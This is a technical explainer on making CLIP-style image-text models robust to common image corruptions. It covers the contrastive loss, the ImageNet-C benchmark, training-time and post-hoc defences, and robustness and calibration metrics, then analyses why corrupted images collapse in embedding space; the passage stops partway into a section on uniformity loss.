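# Making CLIP-style models robust to image corruptions: training-time and post-hoc methods compared

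## How CLIP-style models work and where a defence can be added

CLIP-style models are neural networks that match images with text. OpenAI released the original, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), in 2021, having trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying texts (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Given a photograph and a list of possible descriptions, such a model picks the description that fits best, even for categories it was not specifically trained to recognise. Other groups have since built models on the same plan, including ALIGN, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP. Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed ways to adapt these models in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* and found that most researchers still use CLIP itself.

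These models lose accuracy when the picture is poor. *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to adapt CLIP during use, reports a test on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with artificial degradations. The image encoder was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Under Gaussian noise (random grain on every pixel) at the strongest of five settings, CLIP labelled 37.92% of the images correctly, compared with 90.1% of the clean originals. Guessing would give 10%. Noise that strong on images only 32 pixels wide is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary bad photograph.

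### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

A CLIP-style model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of matching pictures and captions point in similar directions.

Suppose a training batch contains $N$ image-caption pairs. The encoders produce image embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and text embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$, all scaled to length 1. The product $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$: it equals 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The batch gives an $N \times N$ grid of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal and mismatches everywhere else. The contrastive loss is

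$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].
$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption, among all $N$ captions, given image $i$. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the correct image, among all $N$ images, given caption $i$. The loss falls as both probabilities approach 1, so minimising it pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart.

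The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that divides every similarity before the exponential. A small temperature magnifies differences in similarity, which gives the most similar option a larger share of the probability. CLIP learns the temperature along with its other weights, starting from 0.07 and capping the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100.

This loss includes neither class labels nor image quality. The image encoder lowers the loss by capturing whatever in the image helps distinguish the right caption from the others in the batch.

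### From similarities to a label

Zero-shot classification reuses the same arithmetic. The user writes a short text for each candidate class, typically from a template such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each into an embedding $t_c$. The image encoder turns the picture $x$ into an embedding $f_x$. The probability of class $y$ among $C$ candidates is

$$
p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(f_x,\,t_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{\cos(f_x,\,t_c)/\tau}},
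$$

and the model answers with the most probable class. No labelled example of any class enters the process.

In an example on the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model compares an image of a diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and returns probabilities of 0.9928, 0.0042 and 0.0030. The released model multiplies cosine similarities by 100, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. The table below uses invented similarities that give nearly the same probabilities.

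| Text | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Exponential, relative to the largest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a diagram | 0.255 | 25.5 | 1 | 0.993 |
| a dog | 0.200 | 20.0 | 0.0041 | 0.004 |
| a cat | 0.197 | 19.7 | 0.0030 | 0.003 |

The last column is each exponential divided by the sum of all three. The gap between similarities determines the outcome, and a gap of 0.055 is enough for near certainty. This sensitivity also makes the model fragile. If noise in the picture lowered the similarity to "a diagram" by 0.06, to 0.195, and left the other two unchanged, the probabilities would become 0.258, 0.426 and 0.316, and the model would predict "a dog". The noise causes this error by changing the image embedding, while the text embeddings stay the same.

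### The four families of common corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the field's standard list of corruptions. It defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of degradations that occur in ordinary use. Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure that concerns small changes an attacker computes to fool a particular classifier. Corruptions such as fog and sensor noise do not depend on the classifier, so a defence against them may not work against adversarial changes, or vice versa.

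Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 corruptions in four families.

| Family | Corruption and typical cause |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (the discrete nature of light); impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus (subject out of focus); frosted glass (shooting through a textured pane); motion (fast camera movement); zoom (camera moving rapidly towards the subject) |
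| Weather | Snow; frost (ice crystals on a lens or window); fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast (lighting and the colour of the object); elastic distortion (small regions stretched or squeezed); pixelation (enlarging a low-resolution image); JPEG compression |

The boundaries between corruption families are partly conventional, so averages per family from different papers may not cover the same images. For example, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists brightness as a digital corruption.

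Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying every corruption at five severities to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. This produced 75 degraded copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Each image keeps its original label, so researchers can compare a model's answers on the same photograph with and without the corruption.

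Severity is an index into a list of strengths. In the copy of the corruption code included in YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, the five strengths for Gaussian noise on 64-pixel images are standard deviations of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Other corruptions have their own lists and units, so fog and JPEG compression at severity 3 do not obscure an image equally. Where possible, the code varies the pattern between images, so each foggy photograph has different fog.

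The benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage, which matters when a method targets noise. The CIFAR versions follow the same scheme on a smaller scale. Each corruption file in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) holds the 10,000 test images at severities 1 to 5.

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the 15 corruptions only for testing, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it would be against unfamiliar corruptions. For development, they supplied four others, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation. They also asked researchers to state clearly whether a model had trained on the test corruptions, which is relevant to any method that adds noise or blur to training images.

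### What CLIP saw during its original training

According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the only augmentation (random alteration of the images during training) used for the original CLIP models was a random square crop. Cropping changes which part of the scene is in view but adds no noise, blur, fog or compression, so any corrupted images that CLIP met in training were already corrupted when they were collected from the web.

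Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public dataset of image-caption pairs from the web, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found images resembling all four families of corruption. They concluded that most ImageNet-C corruptions are now familiar to models trained on web-scale data, and that CLIP's good scores on older robustness benchmarks may be partly due to having seen such images in training. OpenAI trained CLIP on its own dataset, though that dataset probably contains similar images. The search also did not measure how common or how severe the corruptions are.

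Maharana and colleagues suggest instead that CLIP does badly on corrupted images because pre-training never optimised its image encoder for them. They offer this as a plausible explanation and did not test it by retraining the model. The two views are compatible if CLIP did see corrupted images during pre-training, but only haphazardly. A blurred photograph on the web comes with its own caption and usually without its sharp original, so the loss does not directly push the two versions towards the same embedding. Where a caption mentions the fog or blur, the loss rewards the encoder for registering the degradation, even though ignoring it would help classification. Training on deliberately corrupted images can keep the caption fixed as the image degrades.

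### Four points of intervention

A defence can first be added during pre-training. Corruption-aware augmentation corrupts some images before they reach the image encoder but leaves the captions unchanged, so the loss pulls a noisy picture of a dog towards the same text as a clean one. Embedding perturbation adds random noise to the model's internal vectors instead of changing the pixels. Both methods can affect every weight in the model, and neither requires extra work once the model is in use. They need no class labels, but they need the full pre-training set of image-caption pairs and the computing power to process it.

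Augmentation also requires guessing which corruptions will occur, though the guess may not have to be exact. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) argues from a small experiment with CIFAR-10 classifiers that training on images that resemble the corrupted test images can raise benchmark scores, even when the training excludes the test corruption itself. The finding is only suggestive for CLIP because the experiment used ordinary classifiers. Embedding perturbation does not require the engineer to name an image corruption, but whether random noise in the vectors resembles the effect of fog or blur has to be tested.

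Fine-tuning continues to train some or all of a pre-trained model's weights on a smaller dataset. It uses the same kind of optimisation as pre-training and can use the same corrupted images, but it counts as a post-hoc method because it starts from a finished model. It usually needs labelled images from the intended use. Distillation can relax that requirement, since a student model can learn from a teacher's outputs on unlabelled images.

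Fine-tuning works better when the corruption is known in advance. In earlier studies reviewed by Hendrycks and Dietterich, networks fine-tuned on specific corruptions did not become robust to others, and even training on one type of blur generalised poorly to other types. Those networks were much smaller than CLIP and were trained on far less varied data, so CLIP-style models may generalise better. Still, anyone who fine-tunes on corrupted images has to choose which corruptions to include, and may miss some that the camera produces.

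Test-time adaptation (TTA) adapts the model while it is in use. It may update a small part of the weights, adjust the text prompts, or correct the predictions without changing the encoders. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer et al., 2020) introduced a widely copied version for ordinary image classifiers. For each batch of unlabelled test images, it measures the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. It then lowers the entropy by adjusting the scale and shift parameters in the normalisation layers. These parameters make up less than 1% of the weights, and the method does not change the original training.

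Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods need only the test images, not advance knowledge of the corruption. Episodic TTA adapts to one input (a single image or a small batch) and then resets. Online TTA carries its updates forward through a stream of images, so it assumes that past images are a useful guide to the next ones. In the standard online tests, as Maharana and colleagues describe them, the model is tested on one corruption at a time and returned to its original state before the next. A camera in the field gives no signal that the type of corruption has changed. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) also warns that entropy minimisation can accumulate errors, since the model learns from its own predictions, including the wrong ones.

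The last option is to leave the model unchanged and preprocess the image before it reaches the encoder, for example by removing noise, sharpening blur or evening out the contrast. A fixed filter needs no training data, but a learned restoration model needs its own training images, often pairs of damaged and clean versions, and its performance depends on the kinds of damage in them. Using a denoiser assumes that the problem is noise, while contrast correction requires a weaker assumption and can run on every image.

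Image repair and fine-tuning are easy to confuse in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested CLAHE, a contrast correction that evens out brightness region by region, and it helped against most corruptions. But they also fine-tuned the whole network on images corrected the same way, so the gain cannot be attributed to preprocessing alone. Their attempt at denoising worked less well.

The available options depend on the user's access to the model. Pre-training requires enough data and hardware to build a model from scratch. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights, as do the forms of TTA that update them. A user who can only send images to a model on someone else's server can still repair the images first.

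## Measuring the damage and any improvement

Judging any of these defences requires measuring the model's accuracy on clean images and on corrupted copies of the same images, with and without the defence. Researchers combine these accuracies in several ways, and which of two models looks more robust can depend on the one they use.

### Corrupted accuracy and corruption error

Let $A_{c,s}(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and let $E_{c,s}(f) = 1 - A_{c,s}(f)$ be its error rate. Corrupted accuracy on ImageNet-C is the plain average over 15 corruptions and five severities:

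$$
A_{\text{corr}}(f) = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{c,s}(f).
$$

This average gives frost the same weight as JPEG compression. Images from a dashboard camera and a document scanner have very different mixtures of corruptions, so people using either device would do better to reweight the individual scores.

Some corruptions are also much harder than others. Mean corruption error (mCE) adjusts for this by dividing the model's errors by those of a reference model, conventionally AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

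$$
\text{CE}_c(f) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s} E_{c,s}(f)}{\sum_{s} E_{c,s}(\text{AlexNet})}, \qquad \text{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c(f).
$$

Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's average error as 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under brightness changes. A model with 40% error on both would therefore have a corruption error of 45 for noise and 71 for brightness. Any model can serve as the reference, but mCE figures are comparable only if they use the same one. Wang and colleagues also use a different scale, leaving out the factor of 100, so their reference model scores 1.

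Relative corruption error compares how much accuracy the two models lose:

$$
\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{c,s}(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E_{c,s}(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})\right)}.
$$

The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption error over the 15 corruptions. A model can improve on mCE without improving on relative mCE. ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, had an mCE of 76.7, much better than AlexNet, but a relative mCE of 105.0, slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher clean accuracy explained most of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

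Relative mCE has its own weakness because it divides a model's accuracy loss on each corruption by AlexNet's. AlexNet loses 45.1 percentage points to Gaussian noise but only 13.0 to brightness, so a point lost to brightness counts about 3.5 times as much as a point lost to noise. A model can therefore get a bad relative mCE mainly by losing accuracy on easy corruptions such as brightness.

### A worked example

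Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 70% on clean images to 49% on corrupted ones, while model B's falls from 60% to 45%. To simplify the arithmetic, the table treats the 15 corruptions as one, using AlexNet's average error of 78.9% on corrupted images and its error of 43.5% on clean ones.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 70% | 60% | A |
| Corrupted accuracy | 49% | 45% | A |
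| Corruption error | 64.6 | 69.7 | A |
| Accuracy lost | 21 points | 15 points | B |
| Relative corruption error | 59.3 | 42.4 | B |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 70% | 75% | B |

A is the better model to deploy because it is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. B keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, which matters to a researcher who wants to know whether something in B's training limits the damage. But a large share doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since a model that guesses at random keeps all of its clean accuracy on corrupted images.

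### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on corrupted images exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts. A generally better model tends to score higher on altered test sets even without any special defence, so Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed this measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* after evaluating 204 ImageNet models.

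The calculation starts with a group of ordinary models. The tester plots their corrupted accuracy against their clean accuracy, after a logit transformation of both, and fits a straight line. The line predicts the corrupted accuracy of a model with clean accuracy $x$:

$$
\beta(x) = \text{expit}\left(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b\right), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},
$$

where expit is the inverse of logit, and $w$ and $b$ come from the fit. Effective robustness is the distance above the prediction:

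$$
\rho(f) = A_{\text{corr}}(f) - \beta\left(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\right).
$$

With an invented fit of $w = 1$ and $b = -1$, the line predicts accuracy on corrupted images of 46.2% for model A and 35.6% for model B. Their effective robustness is then 2.8 and 9.4 points, so B is more robust by this measure. B would still score higher under any fit that predicts a lead of more than four points for A on corrupted images, given A's ten-point lead on clean images.

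Taori and colleagues also warn that a defence can raise effective robustness while lowering both clean and corrupted accuracy. For example, on a test of small changes between video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, yet the ResNet-50 versions averaged 8.5 points less accuracy than the undefended model. They therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, which is the corrupted accuracy with the defence minus the corrupted accuracy without it, and a useful defence should score above zero on both.

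The prediction depends on how well the line fits. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CIFAR-10-C with models trained on CIFAR-10. After a transformation similar to the logit, clean accuracy explained 99% of the variance in accuracy under fog and 94% under brightness. Gaussian noise was the most notable exception to the pattern. Effective robustness is therefore least dependable for one of the most important corruptions in this subject, and a tester should check the fit for each corruption before using the measure.

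CLIP-style models bring another difficulty, which is that the "clean" test set may suit one model's training data better than another's. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of image-text pairs. When they used ImageNet as the clean test, the CLIP models mostly looked more robust. When they used a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models did. Their remedy is to predict from both clean accuracies at once:

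$$
\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\left(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\right).
$$

For CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, this reduced the average effective robustness from 5.96 points to zero. The tests used natural changes such as sketches and newly collected photographs, so they do not show how much of CLIP's corruption robustness would also disappear. The method also requires knowing the training data, so it cannot be used on OpenAI's original CLIP.

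A practical way around this is to fit the line only to models that share the same pre-training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) supports this for natural distribution shifts. Training on more or less of the same data changed clean accuracy but not effective robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that changing the kind of images did alter effective robustness.

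### Calibration

Accuracy does not show whether a user can trust the probabilities attached to the answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares those probabilities with how often the model is right. The tester sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins according to the probability of the chosen class, then compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_m$:

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|.
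$$

For example, a model's predictions on 1,000 corrupted images might fall into two confidence bins. The first bin has 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7. The second has 400 predictions with an average confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.4. The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.16$, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size, is 16 percentage points.

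A useless classifier can still have a low ECE. For example, a model that guesses among ten equally common classes and always gives a confidence of 10% is perfectly calibrated. Mixing clean and corrupted images in the calculation can also hide miscalibration, because overconfidence on foggy images can cancel underconfidence on clean ones in the same bin. Testers should therefore compute ECE separately for clean images and for each corruption, using the same number of bins throughout.

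Changing CLIP's temperature alters the class probabilities but not their order, so accuracy stays the same while expected calibration error (ECE) can change a great deal. A tester who tunes the temperature should do so on images outside the test set, then keep it fixed. Testers should check calibration especially carefully for test-time methods that minimise entropy, because these methods raise the model's confidence.

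### Scores that look comparable but are not

An average over five severities includes mild corruption, while a severity-5 score includes only the worst. Here is one invented set of accuracies that produces the averages for models A and B:

| Model | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 59% | 51% | 41% | 29% | 49% |
| B | 55% | 51% | 46% | 40% | 33% | 45% |

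B leads A by four points at severity 5, but A would appear to lead by 16 if one paper reported A's average of 49% and another reported B's severity-5 accuracy of 33%. There is no fixed conversion between the two kinds of score, because accuracy falls differently with severity for each model and corruption.

Results at the same severities may still not be comparable if the image files differ. Some researchers apply the corruptions in memory, which skips the JPEG compression of the standard ImageNet-C files and can change results, especially on fine-grained noise.

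Zero-shot scores also need to be reported separately, because the alternatives usually learn from labelled images. A linear probe trains a new classifier on the frozen image embeddings, while fine-tuning can change the encoder too. Suppose a zero-shot model scores 40% on ImageNet-C and a version fine-tuned on noisy ImageNet photographs scores 55%. Some of those 15 points may come from the labels and from training on ImageNet rather than from the noise. The proper control is the same encoder, fine-tuned on the same images for the same number of steps, but without the added noise.

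Training on a target dataset can also make a model less robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) cites several earlier studies in which it improved accuracy on the target distribution but weakened robustness to others. The measured effect depends on the baseline. With ImageNet as the only clean test, Shi and colleagues found that their LAION-trained CLIP models had an average effective robustness of −1.29 points after ordinary fine-tuning, against 5.96 for the zero-shot models. With two clean tests, the fine-tuned models averaged 2.01 and the zero-shot models zero. This reversal is a good reason to report raw accuracy on clean and corrupted images alongside any derived score.

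### Why some corruptions must stay out of training

Even a correctly computed score can exaggerate robustness if the training images resembled the test images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, worked out a way to measure that resemblance. They passed images through a trained classifier before and after an alteration $t$, took the change in the last hidden layer, and averaged it over images. This gives each alteration a vector $g(t)$. The distance between a set of sampled augmentations $\mathcal{A}$ and a corruption is

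$$
d = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left\lVert g(a) - \bar{g}_c \right\rVert,
$$

where $\bar{g}_c$ is the average vector for that corruption. The formula uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because a network needs only a few relevant examples. In a test with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training alterations had fallen almost to zero.

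They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 512 combinations of nine simple image alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation, so distance predicts error poorly for these three.

For the main experiment, they built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on the new benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), as on ImageNet-C (57.7% and 58.1%, respectively). The table shows how much each augmentation method reduced error on the two benchmarks.

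| Augmentation used in training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (learned mixtures of image edits) | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix (several edited copies blended together) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed almost equally well on the familiar corruptions. On the ten new ones, AugMix kept 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. Two of the new corruptions accounted for much of the remaining gains. Without those two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary model, while AugMix still had a lower error of 54.3%.

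Mintun and colleagues checked five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation and found no consistent loss on ImageNet-C̄. This suggests that the augmented models did worse there because the new corruptions were less similar to their training augmentations, rather than harder for any robust model. The gains may well shrink by a different amount for CLIP-style models, but the risk of overstating them is the same whenever someone adds noise during training and then tests on noise.

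Researchers should therefore split corruptions as they split images, with one set for training, another for choosing settings, and a third for the final test. The third set must look different from the first two, not just have different names. The four development corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are a weak check because Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the 15 test corruptions. Post-hoc methods need the same split, since choosing a learning rate for test-time adaptation or the strength of a denoiser by its score on the test corruptions also fits the method to them.

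Web-scale pre-training makes it harder to find test images that are truly unfamiliar to a model. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to provide them, using six artificial distortions such as mosaics of small pictures, bent vertical strips and pasted stickers. In a CLIP model's feature space, the distorted images were at a distance of about 70 from LAION's images, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also cite current models' low scores as evidence of novelty, but this is weaker evidence because they chose and tuned the distortions to be difficult. LAION-C is a good test of generalisation to unfamiliar distortions, but a poor guide to performance in real-world conditions such as security camera footage at dusk.

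A manufacturer that knows which corruption its camera produces can still train a model on it. The model's score on new photographs with that corruption is a valid measure of how well it handles the corruption, but the score should not be included in an average labelled "unseen corruptions".

### Chance differences and real photographs

Training the same recipe with different random seeds gives different models. In the ImageNet experiments of Mintun and colleagues, AugMix's average error on ImageNet-C had a standard deviation of 0.7 points over five runs. Error on individual corruptions can vary much more. For Patch Gaussian, the standard deviation on one type of noise was 2.9 points. A half-point gain from a single run is therefore weak evidence, and a three-point gain on one corruption may be too.

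The number of test images also limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points with 50,000 images and 4.4 with 500. ImageNet-C's 75 corrupted versions do not remove this uncertainty, since they all show the same 50,000 photographs. Comparing two models image by image usually gives a tighter estimate of their difference than comparing their separate margins of error.

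Robustness to synthetic corruptions also may not carry over to images outside the benchmark. Across models with extra training data or some measure to improve robustness, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. A good ImageNet-C score therefore does not prove general reliability, although the comparison doesn't directly test real blur or sensor noise because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs rather than degraded ones. The most informative test photographs come from the camera and conditions of the intended use, ideally with a sharp, well-lit picture of each scene to establish the label and the clean score.

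### A measurement protocol

1. Measure clean accuracy with and without the defence, using the same classes, image size and text templates. Keep zero-shot, linear-probe and fine-tuned results apart.
2. Report accuracy for every corruption at every severity, then the average. Add mCE or effective robustness only with the reference model or fitted line stated.
3. List the corruptions used for training and for tuning, and reserve visibly different ones for a single final test.
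4. Report ECE on clean images and on each corruption, with the temperature and number of bins fixed in advance.
5. Repeat any training with at least three seeds and give the spread. For online test-time adaptation, also vary the order of the images.
6. Finish with labelled, naturally degraded photographs that played no part in training or tuning, and report their number and the margin of error.

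## Finding out why corrupted images are misclassified

A benchmark score measures how much accuracy a model loses but not the cause of the loss, which determines the right remedy. If the encoder still detects the dog in a foggy photograph but mixes it with a strong signal from the fog, adjusting a small part of the model may be enough. If the encoder no longer detects the dog, fixing the error requires repairing the image or retraining the encoder.

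### Corrupted images get similar embeddings

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, found that CLIP's embeddings of different images move closer together as the corruption becomes more severe. They call this variance collapse.

Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $\bar z_c$ the average embedding of the $N_c$ images in class $c$, and $\bar z$ the average over all images. With $C$ classes, the two variances are

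$$
V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert \bar z_c - \bar z\rVert^2, \qquad
V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert z_i - \bar z_c\rVert^2 .
$$

Total variance is made up of between-class variance, which is large when the class averages lie far apart, and within-class variance, which is large when images of the same class differ from one another. Classification is easiest when between-class variance is high and within-class variance is low. A fall in within-class variance alone would therefore help, but both fell under all 15 corruptions.

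On CIFAR-100-C, Bao and colleagues compared these variances with accuracy in 76 settings (15 corruptions at five severities, plus the clean images). The correlation with accuracy was 0.98 for between-class variance, 0.94 for total variance and 0.86 for within-class variance. These correlations are weaker evidence of a cause than their size suggests, because severity affects both variance and accuracy. Anything that falls steadily as severity increases will correlate with accuracy.

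### A shared signal in a toy example

Suppose a clean image of class 1 has the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and a clean image of class 2 has $(0, 1, 0)$. Corruption adds the same signal $k$ to both, giving $(1, 0, k)$ and $(0, 1, k)$. Their dot product is $k^2$ and each has length $\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so their cosine similarity is

$$
\cos = \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}.
$$

The last column below uses the text embeddings $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and gives the correct text's lead in similarity over the wrong one.

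| Corruption signal $k$ | Similarity of the two images | Between-class variance | Lead of the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The images become much more alike, but the correct text still scores highest. A shared signal that favours neither text lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer. In the earlier diagram example, a signal with $k = 2$ would shrink every gap in similarity by a factor of $\sqrt5$, and the probability of "a diagram" would fall from 0.993 to about 0.86.

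The shared corruption signal causes an error only in combination with something else, such as a text embedding that points partly in the same direction. If the text for class 2 were $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$, an image of class 1 would match it better than its own text once $k$ exceeded 1.67. At $k=2$ the model would assign both images to class 2. Random noise in the embedding could also cause an error, because the shared signal has already made the correct class's lead small.

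### The theory behind variance collapse

Bao and colleagues prove a more general version of this for two equally common classes. They assume that the encoder represents each image as a vector with four separate parts:

- a class signal, equal to $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other;
- $d_{\text{irr}}$ entries for irrelevant features such as the background, each randomly $+1$ or $-1$;
- a corruption signal $s\delta$, identical for every image, where $s$ is the severity;
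- $d_{\text{noise}}$ entries of random noise, each $+s$ or $-s$.

The vector then passes through a simplified normalisation layer and the model scales it to length 1. Before that last step, every vector has the same squared length:

$$
D(s) = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_{\text{noise}}\right).
$$

As the number of images grows, the variances approach

$$
V_{\text{between}} \to \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{D(s)}, \qquad
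V_{\text{within}} \to \frac{d_{\text{irr}} + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}{D(s)}.
$$

Between-class variance always falls with severity, because its numerator stays fixed while $D(s)$ grows. Within-class variance falls only if the shared signal is strong enough compared with the random noise, meaning $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 > (d_{\text{noise}}/d_{\text{irr}})\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The table illustrates this with $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = d_{\text{irr}} = 4$. The mostly shared corruption has $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = 8$ and $d_{\text{noise}} = 2$, and the mostly random one has $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = 1$ and $d_{\text{noise}} = 9$.

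| Severity $s$ | Between-class variance, either corruption | Within-class variance, mostly shared | Within-class variance, mostly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The measured fall in within-class variance is therefore better explained by a shared signal than by random scatter. This seems to hold even for Gaussian noise, which is random from pixel to pixel, probably because the encoder responds to the graininess that all the noisy images share.

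The theorem does not derive accuracy, though, and its formulas limit what a shared signal can explain. Dividing one variance by the other gives $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(d_{\text{irr}} + s^2 d_{\text{noise}})$, which does not contain $\delta$, so in this model only random noise makes the classes overlap more relative to their spread. A classifier retrained on the corrupted embeddings could ignore the shared signal, but zero-shot classification relies on text embeddings that the corruption does not change.

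The theorem also assumes that the class signal keeps its full strength, but heavy blur can remove the detail that identifies an object. Variance measurements can't distinguish a stronger corruption signal from a weaker class signal. For example, doubling the corruption signal can give $(1, 0, 2)$, while halving the class signal gives $(0.5, 0, 1)$. These vectors point in the same direction, so they are identical after scaling to length 1.

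Intervening on the between-class variance provides better evidence. Bao and colleagues adjusted the normalisation weights at test time to increase this variance, which they estimated from the model's own predictions. On the four corruptions they plotted, the true between-class variance and accuracy rose together. This suggests that some of the class signal survives corruption and that the collapse in variance contributes to the errors. The test doesn't isolate the effect of variance, because the weight updates can change other properties of the embeddings and the full method also adjusts the text embeddings.

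### Hard images do not all have the same problem

Accuracy can be low without a collapse of the image embeddings. *Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) compared corrupted images with other kinds of difficult image, using a ViT-B/16 CLIP model trained on LAION data. Its main measure was the uniformity loss, the average of $\exp(-\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert^2)$ over pairs of image embeddings. This loss equals 1 when all the embeddings coincide and falls as they spread out.

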